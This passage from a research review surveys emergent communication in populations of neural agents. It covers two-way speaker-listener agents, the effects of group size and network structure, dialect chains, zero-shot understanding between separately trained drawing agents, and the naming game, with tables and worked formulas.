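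The objective also does not explain why larger partitioned populations developed more compositional codes. Agents need compatible codes to understand each other, but a non-compositional code that they all share gets the same reward as a compositional one. The preference for compositional codes therefore has to come from learning. New listeners plausibly learn these codes faster, which may help the codes spread from agent to agent, but the experiments did not test this.

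Standard training can also lead to a common code when messages are not arbitrary. Kim trained fully connected groups without partitioning, letting every listening module learn from every speaking module. The agents communicated by drawing sketches, and larger groups became better at understanding strangers. Training time grew only modestly with group size, which Kim takes as evidence that the agents were not learning each partner's habits separately. Unlike in the game of Michel and colleagues, gradients pass from the listener through the drawing to the speaker. But the more important difference may be that a sketch can resemble its object. A listener can use that resemblance to understand a speaker it has never met, which it cannot do with arbitrary symbols.

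## Populations whose agents both speak and listen

Partitioned training gets agents to share a code by letting each listener learn only from its own speaker. People learn from everyone they listen to and still end up speaking much alike, perhaps because listeners also have to speak. In 1960 the linguist Charles Hockett listed interchangeability, the ability of speakers to produce any message they can understand, among the basic properties of language. Galke and colleagues thought that neural agents behave unlike people partly because they lack this property, and cited evidence that the brain uses shared mechanisms to produce and understand speech.

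Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of agents that both speak and listen. These agents nearly always agreed on which symbol to use. Agents with fixed roles communicated almost as well but hardly agreed on symbols.

### One set of representations for two roles

In this referential game, both agents see the whole scene. The speaker must identify one item, the topic, using a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. The listener sees the same items in a different order and must point to the topic. Some scenes consist of three colours, and others, from the ManyNames dataset, pair a photographed object with one distractor. The hardest contain ten photographs, either of celebrities' faces or of everyday life.

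Each agent has two small networks. One turns an item into a list of 64 numbers, and the other does the same for a symbol. The similarity between item e and symbol w is the dot product of the two lists, f(e) and g(w), divided by the square root of 64:

sim(e, w) = f(e) · g(w) / 8.

An agent uses these similarities whether it is speaking or listening. When it listens, it points to the item most similar to the symbol it received. When it speaks, it needs a symbol that fits the topic better than anything else in the scene, so it gives every symbol a discrimination score:

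δ(w) = sim(topic, w) − log Σ exp(sim(e, w)),

where the sum runs over the distractors. The logarithm is a smooth approximation of the highest similarity among the distractors, and it lets the agent learn from all of them rather than just the closest. Suppose the topic is a teal patch, next to a blue one and a red one:

| Symbol | Similarity to teal (topic) | Similarity to blue | Similarity to red | Discrimination score |
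|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1.02 |
| ki | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.03 |

"Ba" fits teal better than "ki" does, but it fits blue even better, so a listener with the same similarities would point to the blue patch. The speaker therefore says "ki". In a comparison group, speakers chose symbols only by their similarity to the topic. They succeeded 38 per cent of the time on faces and 10 per cent of the time, which is chance, on everyday photographs. Otherwise similar agents that used the score succeeded about 98 per cent of the time on both.

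The score comes from earlier work by the same group without neural networks. In *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024), agents start with no words. Each agent builds its own list of words, each with a meaning and a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the word has worked. A speaker considers only words that fit the topic better than any other item, and invents one if it has none. After a success, both agents raise the word's number by 0.1 and slightly lower those of competing words. The neural agents cannot invent words, so their 100 symbols start with random representations.

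### Learning from a single interaction

After every interaction, the two agents update separately, and no gradient passes between them. The speaker's loss is

−R × log π(w),

where π(w) is the probability it gave to the symbol it sent, and R is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. A successful symbol thus becomes more likely for similar topics in similar scenes, at the expense of the symbols that competed with it.

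The listener's loss has two parts:

−log p(topic | w) − 0.2 × log π(w).

The first part is small when the listener would point to the topic on hearing w. The second part is the imitation loss, where π(w) is the probability that the listener itself would have used w for this topic. If the listener gives the topic a probability of 0.5 and would have said w with probability 0.1, the parts are 0.69 and 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.46, for a total of 1.15.

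Even without the imitation loss, learning to understand a symbol would affect how the agent speaks. When the agent learns to interpret "ki" as teal, it increases the similarity between the two, which also makes it more likely to say "ki" for teal. A fixed-role listener makes the same adjustment but never speaks.

The agents of Toquebiau and colleagues imitate whoever is speaking, even after a failure, once the game has revealed the topic. In the 2022 experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues, the researchers instead periodically chose the most accurate of a few speakers as a teacher for the others.

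### Fixed roles and two-way agents compared

To test the importance of two-way agents, the researchers also trained populations in which half the agents always spoke and the other half always listened. All populations had ten agents and two million interactions in total. The table gives success, then conventionality, in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

| Scenes | Fixed roles | Two-way, no imitation | Two-way, with imitation |
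|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 97.36 / 5.84 | 99.54 / 76.46 | 99.13 / 93.18 |
| Two objects (ManyNames) | 97.91 / 1.55 | 99.11 / 53.81 | 99.61 / 94.11 |
| Ten faces | 88.54 / 13.83 | 98.63 / 68.42 | 97.41 / 82.74 |
| Ten everyday photographs | 82.55 / 10.05 | 97.91 / 66.51 | 96.53 / 81.91 |

On ManyNames, success was nearly the same with fixed roles (97.91 per cent) as with two-way agents (99.61 per cent), but conventionality was 1.55 per cent with fixed roles and 94.11 per cent with two-way agents. Speakers choosing at random among 100 symbols would match 1 per cent of the time. About 20 symbols made up 95 per cent of what the five fixed speakers said, which would be consistent with each using about four and sharing hardly any. The ten two-way agents needed only about four between them.

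Fixed-role listeners can learn all these private codes because nothing in their objective favours a common one. Agents in this experiment could do so with only about 52,000 parameters, so memory would have to be much more limited to force speakers to agree on a code.

Most of the gain in conventionality came from letting agents both speak and listen. Imitation added between 14 and 40 percentage points and slightly lowered success in three of the four settings. A higher imitation weight worsens this trade-off. On faces, raising the weight from 0.2 to 1 increased conventionality from 83 to 87 per cent but lowered success from 97 to 89 per cent. Imitation helped little in populations with fixed roles. Their conventionality on faces was 19 per cent at a weight of 0.2 and 34 per cent at a weight of 1, where success fell to 77 per cent.

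However, the researchers changed two things at once. Their two-way agents alternate roles and use one set of parameters for both. Lian and colleagues trained pairs of agents whose speaking and listening parts shared only some parameters, and the two skills diverged without self-talk. Larger populations may need less sharing, because three or more agents who all meet are under pressure to agree anyway. Training a population of two-way agents with separate parameters on the same game would test this.

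Agents can reach high conventionality with symbols that do not name things. Four symbols cannot name the objects in 25,000 everyday scenes, but they can mark contrasts between two pictures, as the symbols of Bouchacourt and Baroni's pairs did. With ten faces per scene, the agents used about 36 symbols. The researchers compared these symbols with human descriptions of the photographs, which the agents had not been given. One symbol tended to go with smiling, young and blond people, and another with older, grey-haired men. The symbols stood for combinations of traits that often occur together rather than for single traits.

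### When the vocabulary is small

If fixed-role speakers keep private codes because they have room for them, a smaller vocabulary should force them to share one. Toquebiau and colleagues found this when they varied the vocabulary on faces from 2 to 500 symbols. With fixed roles, conventionality fell from 80.5 per cent with 10 symbols to 18.5 with 100 and 6.1 with 500. For two-way agents, vocabulary size stopped mattering at 35 symbols. With 35 to 500 symbols available, they settled on 31 to 35, with conventionality above 81 per cent and success above 96.

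With fewer symbols, two-way agents still agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, but they did not always succeed. With two symbols, a listener can point to at most two of the ten faces in any scene, so it can be right at most 20 per cent of the time, and the agents reached 19.84 per cent. With ten symbols the limit is 100 per cent, and they reached 76 per cent.

If the agents have fixed roles, an experimenter who wants a common code therefore has to find a vocabulary that is large enough for the task but too small for private codes. The right size depends on the pictures and the number of candidates, so it is hard to know in advance.

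### From ten agents to a thousand

In the runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, which gave each agent about 100,000 interactions on ManyNames, conventionality held up better than success:

| Agents | Total interactions | Success (%) | Conventionality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 98.97 | 91.23 |
| 100 | 5 million | 97.40 | 91.62 |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.89 | 92.01 |

The learning curves of all three populations seemed to be heading for the same levels, so the lower success may only be a delay.

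This leaves open whether larger populations of two-way agents develop more systematic languages, as larger groups of people do. A one-symbol message has no parts, so it cannot be compositional. Toquebiau and colleagues suggest giving the speaker a recurrent network that can produce several symbols in a row. Agents might then find it harder to agree, because there are many more ways to describe the same thing.

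### Teaching the language to a newcomer

Conventions should make a language easier to pass on, because a newcomer hears the same word from everyone. To test this, the researchers trained populations of 100 agents on the colour scenes with imitation weights from 0 to 1, which produced different degrees of conventionality. When a population reached 95 per cent success, they added an untrained agent and counted the interactions it needed to reach 95 per cent as a listener, repeating this 30 times for each weight. Newcomers needed about 10,000 interactions on average when the population had trained without imitation and fewer than 5,000 when the weight was 1.

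Chaabouni and colleagues showed in 2020 that new listeners learn compositional codes faster, but that result concerns the structure of one speaker's code rather than agreement among a hundred speakers, as here. Imitation also reduced the number of symbols in common use, from about 20 to 9 for the colour scenes in the populations of ten. A newcomer might therefore learn faster because the speakers agree or because there are fewer symbols to learn, and the researchers mention both reasons. One could separate the two by comparing populations that use the same number of symbols but agree to different degrees.

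The experiment shows that a conventional language is easier for newcomers to understand. It doesn't show whether they would speak the language or teach it to others, because they only listened.

### Batches and partners

In most neural experiments, a speaker and a listener play a batch of games, usually between 32 and 1,024, and then update once using the average. This makes learning more stable. Toquebiau and colleagues instead update after every interaction, so an agent can use what it has learned with its next partner.

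The comparison of the two approaches used faces, 100 agents and ten million interactions, with the learning rate tuned separately for each batch size. Success and conventionality were highest without batches and fell as the batch grew from 10 to 100 to 500. Each agent takes part in about 200,000 interactions. With batches of 500, it is updated only 400 times and meets each of its 99 partners about four times, for 500 interactions each time.

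Batches could do harm either because agents learn less often or because they spend too long with one partner. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers trained another set of agents that stayed with the same partner for 10, 100 or 500 interactions but updated after each one. These agents also became less successful as the sessions grew longer, so frequent partner changes seem to help. In sessions of 10 and 100 interactions, they did better than agents that updated once per batch, so frequent updates seem to help too.

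The comparison gives all populations the same number of interactions. This puts batches at a disadvantage, because a computer can process a batch of games much faster than the same games one by one, so an experimenter who uses batches can run more games in the same time. For a model of human conversation, though, the number of interactions is the better measure, because people talk to one partner at a time and can learn from each exchange.

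### Speaking and listening at the same time

Two-way agents do not have to take turns. In the foraging game of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, both agents send a symbol at every step while they move towards the more valuable of two items. Each agent has one recurrent network that takes in what the agent sees, its position and its partner's last symbol, and produces a move and a new symbol. The agents share no parameters and learn only from their own experience. Toquebiau and colleagues describe their work as the first to train populations of two-way agents in a fully distributed way without human language, but the 2025 foraging agents seem to fit that description too.

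The symbols an agent sends during an episode form a string, so the researchers could measure topographic similarity by comparing these strings with the scores and positions of the items. They trained populations of 2 to 15 agents in which every agent met every other agent. When agents played only with others, topographic similarity rose with population size up to about six agents and then levelled off. When they also played with copies of themselves, it rose more steadily and levelled off at 12 to 15 agents.

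However, pairs whose agents also played with themselves had the highest topographic similarity. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues caution against concluding that two agents are enough, because such a language may be overfitted to one partner and not work with others. This is plausible, but they did not compare how well outsiders could learn the languages of pairs and of larger populations. A newcomer test like the one on colour scenes would be a good way to check.

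Some of the difference between population sizes may also be noise. The researchers ran each experiment only three times, and for three agents playing with one another, topographic similarity averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

Without self-play, language similarity jumped between populations of two and three agents, then changed little in larger ones. With self-play, it was high at every population size. Kim and Oh reported in 2021 that larger populations developed less similar languages. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suspect this happened because the agents in that study communicated in only one direction and trained centrally.

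The researchers also tested whether agents could communicate about things no longer in view, which linguists call displacement. In a second game, two items appear at different times, and the agents must collect them in that order. They can exchange symbols only when they stand next to each other, by which time an item may be out of sight. Three agents trained together succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time. A simple classifier could predict when and where items had appeared from the messages alone, with better than chance accuracy.

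### Word order and case marking in groups

Lian and colleagues studied a different effect of group size. Their agents begin by learning a small artificial language, as people do in many laboratory experiments, which makes the agents easier to compare with people. *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (2025) uses the same framework, NeLLCom-X, to study languages that mark some grammatical objects but not others.

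In the group experiment, all agents first learned a language that puts the subject first in half the sentences and the object first in the other half, and marks half the objects. "Tom Jerry mk chase" can only mean that Tom chases Jerry, but without the marker "mk" it could also mean that Jerry chases Tom. The efficient solutions are again a fixed order without markers or a free order with a marker on every object. In an earlier experiment, people who learned such languages made a similar trade-off.

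The agents then talked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 20, with everyone speaking to everyone else. Each agent had about 200 turns with others and talked to itself after every ten turns. Each turn with others covered 320 meanings. An agent in a pair spoke to its partner for 100 turns, while an agent in a group of 20 spoke to each partner for only six. Success rose along similar curves at every group size, from about 25 per cent to between 60 and 80 per cent.

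To see whether a group was economical, the researchers pooled everything its members said and measured how often they used the marker and how much their word order varied. They measured variation as entropy, which is 1 bit if both orders are equally common and 0 if everyone always uses the same one. Economical groups should use many markers only if their entropy is high, so the two measures should be correlated across groups. The rank correlation was only 0.32 for pairs, which often kept markers they did not need, and it rose steadily with group size to 0.73 for groups of 20. When Lian (2025), in *Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents via artificial language learning*, trained pairs for twice as long, their correlation rose only to 0.33.

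The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The researchers trained 200 agents at each group size, which makes 100 pairs but only ten groups of 20. With ten groups, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

The fall in entropy is stronger evidence that larger groups regularise their language. If one agent always put the subject first and another always put the object first, each would be perfectly regular, but their pooled entropy would be 1 bit. Larger groups would therefore tend to have high entropy if their members settled on an order independently. But groups of 8 and 20 had lower average entropy than groups of 2 and 4, so their members must have moved towards a common order.

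This is one of the few experiments in which larger groups of neural agents improved their language without partitioned training or varied learning speeds. The agents started with a working grammar and made it more economical, whereas the people in the human experiment had to build theirs from unrelated names. The networks were also small, with 16 units in the recurrent layer, compared with at least 64 in the experiments of Rita and colleagues. Limited memory is the other feature that Galke and colleagues thought neural agents lacked. Lian and colleagues used the same network size throughout, so we cannot tell how much of the group-size effect depends on it.

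## Separate communities: dialects, contact and strangers

Agents that all meet one another often end up with a shared code. Human languages, however, differ from place to place and change when communities come into contact. Reproducing this requires several groups, or one group whose members meet only some of the others. Such experiments also allow the hardest new-partner test, in which an agent must communicate with a member of a group that its own group has never met.

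### When two communities meet

In 2019, Graesser and colleagues brought separately trained communities of neural agents into contact. They used their game of matching captions to partly visible pictures, with messages of eight binary digits. The agents' reward depended on how much the messages improved their guesses, so they could not do well by guessing alone.

The researchers trained two communities of ten until each had its own code. They then gave every pair of agents from different communities a fixed chance of a link. Linked agents played with each other, while everyone went on playing within their own community. These are the results after 200,000 plays, with twice as many games between the communities as within them:

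| Chance of a link | Expected links, out of 100 pairs | Success between communities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 42.1 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 51.1 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 65.6 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 66.7 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 66.3 |

Adding links beyond about 20 made no further difference. More frequent contact between the communities also helped. When the chance of a link was 0.2, agents that had never played together succeeded 65.6 per cent of the time when games between the communities were twice as common as games within them, and 52.4 per cent when half as common.

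Agents with a link to the other community learned the new common code first, and the rest soon caught up without ever playing with an outsider. But if the chance of a link is 0.2, an agent has no links with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so only about two of the twenty agents would have had none. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how well a code spreads when only a few members of a community have outside contact.

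To find out whose code had survived, the researchers had agents from before the contact play with agents from after it. One community always had ten members and the other had between three and ten. When the sizes were clearly unequal, the agents after contact understood the larger community's old code almost perfectly but scored at about chance with the smaller community's, so the minority code had died out. When the sizes were equal or nearly so, the agents understood both old codes better than chance but neither fully. Graesser and colleagues compare these mixtures to creoles, languages that develop from contact between other languages.

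Linguists often describe creoles as simpler than the languages they come from, and the mixed codes seemed simpler too. The researchers measured complexity by the entropy of an agent's messages, which is low if the agent nearly always sends the same message in a given situation. Entropy fell after contact, and fell most when the communities had similar sizes.

However, entropy measures how much agents vary their messages, not how complex their grammar is. A language full of irregular forms would have low entropy if everyone always used the same ones. Longer training alone may also lower entropy by making agents surer of their messages. The larger fall in balanced mixtures suggests that contact played a part, but a comparison with communities that kept training without contact would show how much.

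### Dialect chains

People in neighbouring villages can often understand each other even where people at opposite ends of the region cannot. Linguists call this a dialect continuum, and the Scandinavian languages are a well-known example. Graesser and colleagues arranged five communities of five agents in a chain and let each one play only with its neighbours. Neighbouring communities came to understand each other almost as well as members of the same community did, but understanding fell quickly with distance, and the two ends of the chain did no better than chance.

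When the middle community had ten members instead of five, the three central communities understood one another better, but the communities furthest apart understood each other worse. When all five communities had contact with one another, every pair was about equally intelligible, so the continuum came from the pattern of contact. These results are averages over only three runs.

Two years later, Kim and Oh produced dialects without dividing agents into communities, in *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities*. Their agents look for an object, such as a blue circle, in a row of ten coloured shapes. Half the agents can see only colours and the other half only shapes, so the listener needs to know what the speaker sees. Pairs succeed 24 per cent of the time without messages and 97 per cent with them, the maximum possible because a distractor is sometimes identical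 to the target. A group of size N has N agents of each kind, or 2N in total.

The researchers lined up 64 agents of each kind and let each one play only with partners up to j places away. With j = 1, an agent had at most three partners, and many tiny clusters of similar messages formed. Clusters from opposite ends of the line sometimes resembled each other, apparently by accident. With j = 16, an agent had up to 33 partners, and messages varied more gradually with position, as dialects do. Agents that had never played together also understood each other better as j increased.

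### Large groups whose members speak differently

Kim and Oh also let every colour agent play with every shape agent, in groups of up to hundreds of each kind. As the groups grew, different agents' messages about the same thing became less similar, but success stayed about the same. The researchers saw the same pattern with real-number messages, binary messages and a referential game with photographs.

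Later work on the objective of large populations explains how speakers can keep using different codes. If a listener can tell the codes apart, the speakers have no reason to agree on one. Kim and Oh offered another interpretation, that the varied messages might be a sign that larger groups were developing a more systematic language, because people who hear more variation tend to look for patterns. They treated this idea with caution and did not measure how systematic the messages were.

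Their t-SNE plots of the messages seem to contradict the fall in similarity, because in larger groups messages clustered by content and the speakers were harder to tell apart within each cluster. But t-SNE keeps neighbouring points together and distorts longer distances, so the plots cannot show how far apart the messages were.

### Which links matter

Letting everyone play with everyone becomes expensive as a group grows, so Kim and Oh searched for sparse communication graphs that work nearly as well. They used 16 agents of each kind and allowed each agent to speak to only three partners. An evolutionary algorithm proposed graphs, kept the most successful ones and varied them. The table gives average success over all pairs, including those that never trained together:

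| Who speaks to whom | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6 |
| Everyone to the same three partners | 38.4 |
| Everyone to their three nearest partners | 45.4 |
| Everyone to three random partners | 57.8 |
| Graph found by the search | 89.4 |
| Everyone to everyone | 95.0 |

The best graph had less than a fifth of the possible links. It had one hub of each kind, an agent that heard more than 12 of the 16 possible speakers, while most others heard between one and four. Hubs alone are not enough. A graph in which everyone sends messages to the same three partners also has hubs, but it did badly, probably because 13 of the 16 agents on each side never heard a message in training.

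In another search, the researchers penalised each link more heavily the farther apart its two agents were. The best graph had 46 links, mostly between near neighbours with a few long ones, and reached 87.7 per cent. A graph with 74 links, all between neighbours, reached only 45.4 per cent. A few long links therefore seem to keep distant agents' codes compatible.

Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, had already found that long links prevent dialects. In their game, a speaker sends one of four signals, with no object to describe. Both agents choose one of four actions, and they earn a reward if the actions match. To stop agents from always choosing the same action, the researchers penalized any action that an agent had chosen in more than a quarter of its last 100 rounds.

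Researchers trained ten agents in each of four networks: a ring where each agent had two neighbours, a ring with a few extra long links, a random network with about two partners per agent, and a fully connected network. Agents in the random and fully connected networks developed nearly identical codes. In both rings, local codes formed, and individual agents even used different codes for speaking and listening. The more long links the ring had, the more the agents converged on one code.

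The split between speaking and listening fits the argument about three agents, because a plain ring of ten agents has no closed loop with an odd number of agents.

The plain ring earned the most reward, which gave the opposite impression. Dubova and colleagues think its agents had learned to vary their actions to avoid the penalty but were failing to coordinate through their signals. Agreement may also be partly misleading, because the agents in the networks that agreed chose less varied actions. Agents that all favour the same few actions will look as if they share a code even if they pay little attention to the signals.

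The agents also reached agreement on random networks, unlike the people in a 2015 experiment that the researchers cite. In that experiment, large groups reached a common name for something when anyone could meet anyone, but formed many local conventions on rings and random networks.

### Drawing for strangers

In all these experiments, the tested agents came from groups with some direct or indirect contact. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim, the first author of the 2021 study, tested groups that had none. In each of the main experiments, Kim trained 16 separate groups, then paired speakers from one group with listeners from another, which gives 16 × 15 = 240 combinations of a speaking group and a listening group. Kim calls success in this test zero-shot mutual intelligibility, where "zero-shot" means that the two agents have never practiced together.

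The agents communicate by drawing, in a game adapted from *Learning to Draw* (Mihai and Hare, 2021). The speaker looks at a picture and outputs 80 numbers, the coordinates of the two ends of 20 straight strokes. A program draws the strokes, and the listener sees the drawing and ten candidate pictures, one from each class. The pictures are either handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or small colour photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. Because the speaker and the listener see different pictures of the target class, the drawing has to convey the class, such as "seven" or "dog".

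The drawing program has to be smooth for gradients to pass through it. In the version that Mihai and Hare describe, a stroke at distance d from a pixel darkens it by

R = exp(−d² / σ²),

with σ² = 0.0005 on a canvas two units wide. A pixel 0.02 units from the stroke gets an R of 0.45, and one 0.05 units away gets less than 0.01. With several strokes, the brightness of the pixel is the product of 1 − R over all of them. Moving the end of a stroke slightly changes the brightness of nearby pixels slightly, so the listener's error tells the speaker which way to move each stroke.

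Kim stopped training each group when the moving average of its members' success with one another reached 0.95 for digits or 0.60 for photographs, so that groups of different sizes would be equally prepared. The average covered proportionally more results for larger groups because they learn more slowly.

| Pictures | Agents per group | Success with own group | Mean success with strangers | Share of the gap between chance and own group |
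|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 0.95 | 0.229 | 15% |
| Digits | 256 | 0.95 | 0.898 | 94% |
| Photographs | 1 | 0.60 | 0.157 | 11% |
| Photographs | 64 | 0.60 | 0.460 | 72% |

Chance is 0.1, so strangers could barely understand agents that had trained only with themselves. Strangers understood agents from the largest groups almost as well as members of the same group did when the images were digits, but the gap was larger for photographs. At size 256, the median for the 240 combinations was 0.974, well above the mean, so a minority of badly matched groups pulled the mean down.

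Larger groups also did better with strangers when Kim raised or lowered the thresholds, used 10 or 30 strokes, or cut the number of candidates to five, though these checks only covered groups of up to 32. The result also held for photographs of faces, in an experiment with eight groups where both agents saw the same picture. Agents trained alone did no better with strangers when their networks had more than four times as many parameters.

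### Why larger groups become easier to understand

The total training a group needed grew roughly in proportion to its size, with no sign of a curve in a statistical test (p = 0.73 for digits and 0.95 for photographs). If listeners had to learn every speaker's drawings separately, the total would have grown with the square of the group's size.

This is good evidence that members of a group share something, but it does not show why strangers understand it. Graesser and colleagues also found that the number of games each agent needed hardly changed between groups of two and ten, and that separately trained communities still had different codes.

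Kim therefore measured how much agents differed. For speakers, this was the average squared pixel difference between two agents' drawings of the same picture. For listeners, it was how differently two agents scored the candidates. As groups grew, variation within them rose and variation between them fell. In the largest groups, two agents from different groups differed only a little more than two agents from the same group, so knowing which group had made a drawing gave less information about it.

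Kim interprets the variation within groups as the cause. Agents with many partners cannot rely on any one partner's habits, so they have to draw in a way that anyone can understand. That is plausible, but the measurements would look the same if something else that changes with group size, such as the shorter time each pair spends together, caused both trends.

Kim also tested whether both sides need many partners, by training one listener with many speakers and, separately, one speaker with many listeners. Success with strangers rose much more slowly than when everyone played with everyone. All the speakers can adapt to a single listener's peculiarities, and all the listeners can learn a single speaker's drawings, however odd. In symbol games, repeatedly replacing the listener improved a lone speaker's code, but that experiment tested new objects rather than strangers, and the replacements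 started from scratch.

### Do the drawings look like the pictures?

Separate groups could independently arrive at the convention of drawing what they see. To test this, Kim made reference sketches by training the same kind of drawing network without a listener, only to make drawings resemble the picture, as measured by an image classifier with fixed parameters. Agents in larger groups made drawings closer to these references, both pixel by pixel and on a measure of overall similarity. Agents whose drawings were closer to the references also did better with strangers, with correlations between distance and success from −0.50 to −0.74.

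However, the correlations include agents from groups of different sizes. Since larger groups produce both drawings that look more like the pictures and better understanding, some of the relationship would appear even if resemblance had no effect of its own. All the groups also used the same network design and pictures, which could lead them to similar drawings for reasons other than resemblance. People could understand little of the drawings, which remained highly abstract even in the largest groups.

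A better test would vary how closely the drawings resemble the pictures while keeping group size the same. Mihai and Hare did something similar with single pairs. A speaker and listener trained only to succeed at the game produced drawings that people could not read. When the researchers also rewarded the speaker for resemblance, people found the drawings easier to interpret, the agents communicated almost as well as before, and a trained speaker could play the game with a person. The study did not test whether separately trained agents would understand these drawings, but the same method would work for testing this.

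Other work on pairs of agents also suggests that resemblance disappears unless something preserves it. In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2021) let the listener guess after every five strokes and reduced the reward the longer it waited. The drawings became simpler and more like symbols. For example, a rooster might be reduced to its crest. The agents went back to more lifelike drawings for things outside their established conventions.

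Even in pairs, people seem to keep their drawings looking like the objects they depict. In *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions* (Hawkins, Sano and colleagues, 2021), pairs of people repeatedly drew the same objects for each other. Their drawings kept the features that best distinguished the object and did not drift towards arbitrary signs.

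### Why symbols may be different

Kim credits the result to large groups and drawing together, but did not run the experiment with symbols. With symbols it would probably fail, because swapping two symbols throughout a group's code doesn't change the group's results, and nothing before training favours either version. Separate groups would therefore match no better than the separate pairs in the nine-object game, and with ten classes strangers would succeed one time in ten.

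This argument holds for any group size. Two groups of 256 agents could each agree perfectly on their own code and still score 0.1 on average with each other. The two-way agents of Toquebiau and colleagues develop conventions even in large populations, but nothing would lead a second population to choose the same symbols.

Longer messages weaken the argument a little, because some of their properties survive any renaming of symbols. The message "ba ba" still repeats a symbol after a swap, and a short message is still short. Strangers could in principle coordinate on such properties. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found a way to make them do so, using a game where signals take energy and some meanings come up more often than others.

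Suppose three meanings come up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and three signals take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to send. The best code uses the easiest signal for the most common meaning and the hardest for the least common, which takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 units on average. The other five codes take more effort, so agents that find the best code all find the same one. If the meanings were equally common, every code would take 2 units on average. The codes would also be equally good if every signal took the same effort.

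The researchers tested this with five meanings and 17 signals. One signal was the cheapest, and the other 16 came in four sets of four, with the same cost within each set. Ordinary training gave a score of 0.95 with partners and 0.24 with strangers, because each pair picked its own signals from within the sets. The method that solved this compares separately trained pairs to find out which signals are interchangeable. It then trains agents while shuffling those signals, so the agents can only rely on cost. The scores with strangers show that both conditions are necessary:

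| | Meanings equally common | Some meanings commoner |
|---|---|---|
| Signals cost nothing | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Signals cost energy | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The score is the average probability that a listener gives to the right meaning. Always guessing the most common meaning would score 0.20 in the first column and 0.44 in the second, so only agents with both conditions communicated at all well.

Kim describes the drawing result as the first of its kind between separate populations. The experiments with costly signals had already achieved high success between strangers, but with pairs of agents and only five meanings. An earlier version with ten meanings, *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020), was much less successful. Its simulated figures communicated by moving their joints, and again movements used energy and some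 meanings were more frequent than others. None of the agents understood strangers straight away. The researchers then trained an outside observer on some of the figures and tested it on others. Even when they gave it the energy of each movement and prepared the figures beforehand to save energy, it was right only about 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent for always guessing the most common meaning.

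Drawings have an advantage over arbitrary symbols and energy costs because the picture itself suggests what to draw. But the reward in Kim's game does not require drawings to resemble the pictures. The listener processes drawings and candidate pictures with separate networks, so it could learn that a circle stands for a dog if its partners drew a circle for every dog. Separate groups must arrive at similar drawings because networks learn some drawings more easily than others. This tendency is weak without many partners, since agents trained alone score low.

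## Groups of language models that settle on a name

Since 2024, researchers have also run emergent language games with pretrained language models. Unlike networks trained from scratch, these models can already use human languages, and their parameters stay fixed during the game. In the best-known experiments, the agents only have to agree on a name, without describing anything, as in an older model called the naming game.

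### The minimal naming game

Luc Steels introduced the naming game in 1995, as *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) recounts. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reduced it in 2006 to a few rules. A population of N agents has one object to name. Each agent keeps a list of names, which is empty at the start, and every game pairs a random speaker with a random listener:

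1. The speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the listener's list contains the name, the game succeeds, and both agents delete all their other names.
3. If it does not, the game fails, and the listener adds the name.

A short run with four agents might go like this:

| Game | Speaker and listener | Name | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
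|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | ba | failure | ba | ba | – | – |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | ki | failure | ba | ba | ki | ki |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | ba | failure | ba | ba | ki, ba | ki |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | ba | success | ba | ba | ba | ki |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | ba | failure | ba | ba | ba | ki, ba |
| 6 | 4 to 2 | ba | success | ba | ba | ba | ba |

Agent 4 could equally have said "ki" in the last game. Agent 2 would then have added it to its list, and "ki" might still have won. But the population always agrees in the end, because from any state one agent could by chance speak to each of the others twice in a row and use the same name every time, leaving everyone with only that name. This is very unlikely in any short stretch of games, but its probability is never zero.

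In simulations, the number of games before agreement grows as N^1.5. A population ten times as large needs about 32 times as many games, or about three times as many per agent. Baronchelli and colleagues explain the growth by the number of names in circulation. Early on, agents invent about N/2 different names. Their lists then grow until successes remove names as fast as failures add them. Let k be the average length of a list at that point. The listener knows the speaker's name with a probability of about 2k/N, a failure adds one name, and a success removes about 2k. The gains and losses balance when

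1 − 2k/N = (2k/N) × 2k,

which gives k ≈ √N/2 for large N. A game then succeeds with a probability of about 1/√N. Since the success rate after t games is about 3t/N² up to this point, the population gets there after roughly N^1.5/3 games. Clearing out the remaining names takes a further period that also grows as N^1.5. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, found that the time grows only as N log N if the agents start with just two names between them.

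### Twenty-four copies of one model

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a version of this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. Each population usually had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. The copies shared every parameter and differed only in the history in their prompts.

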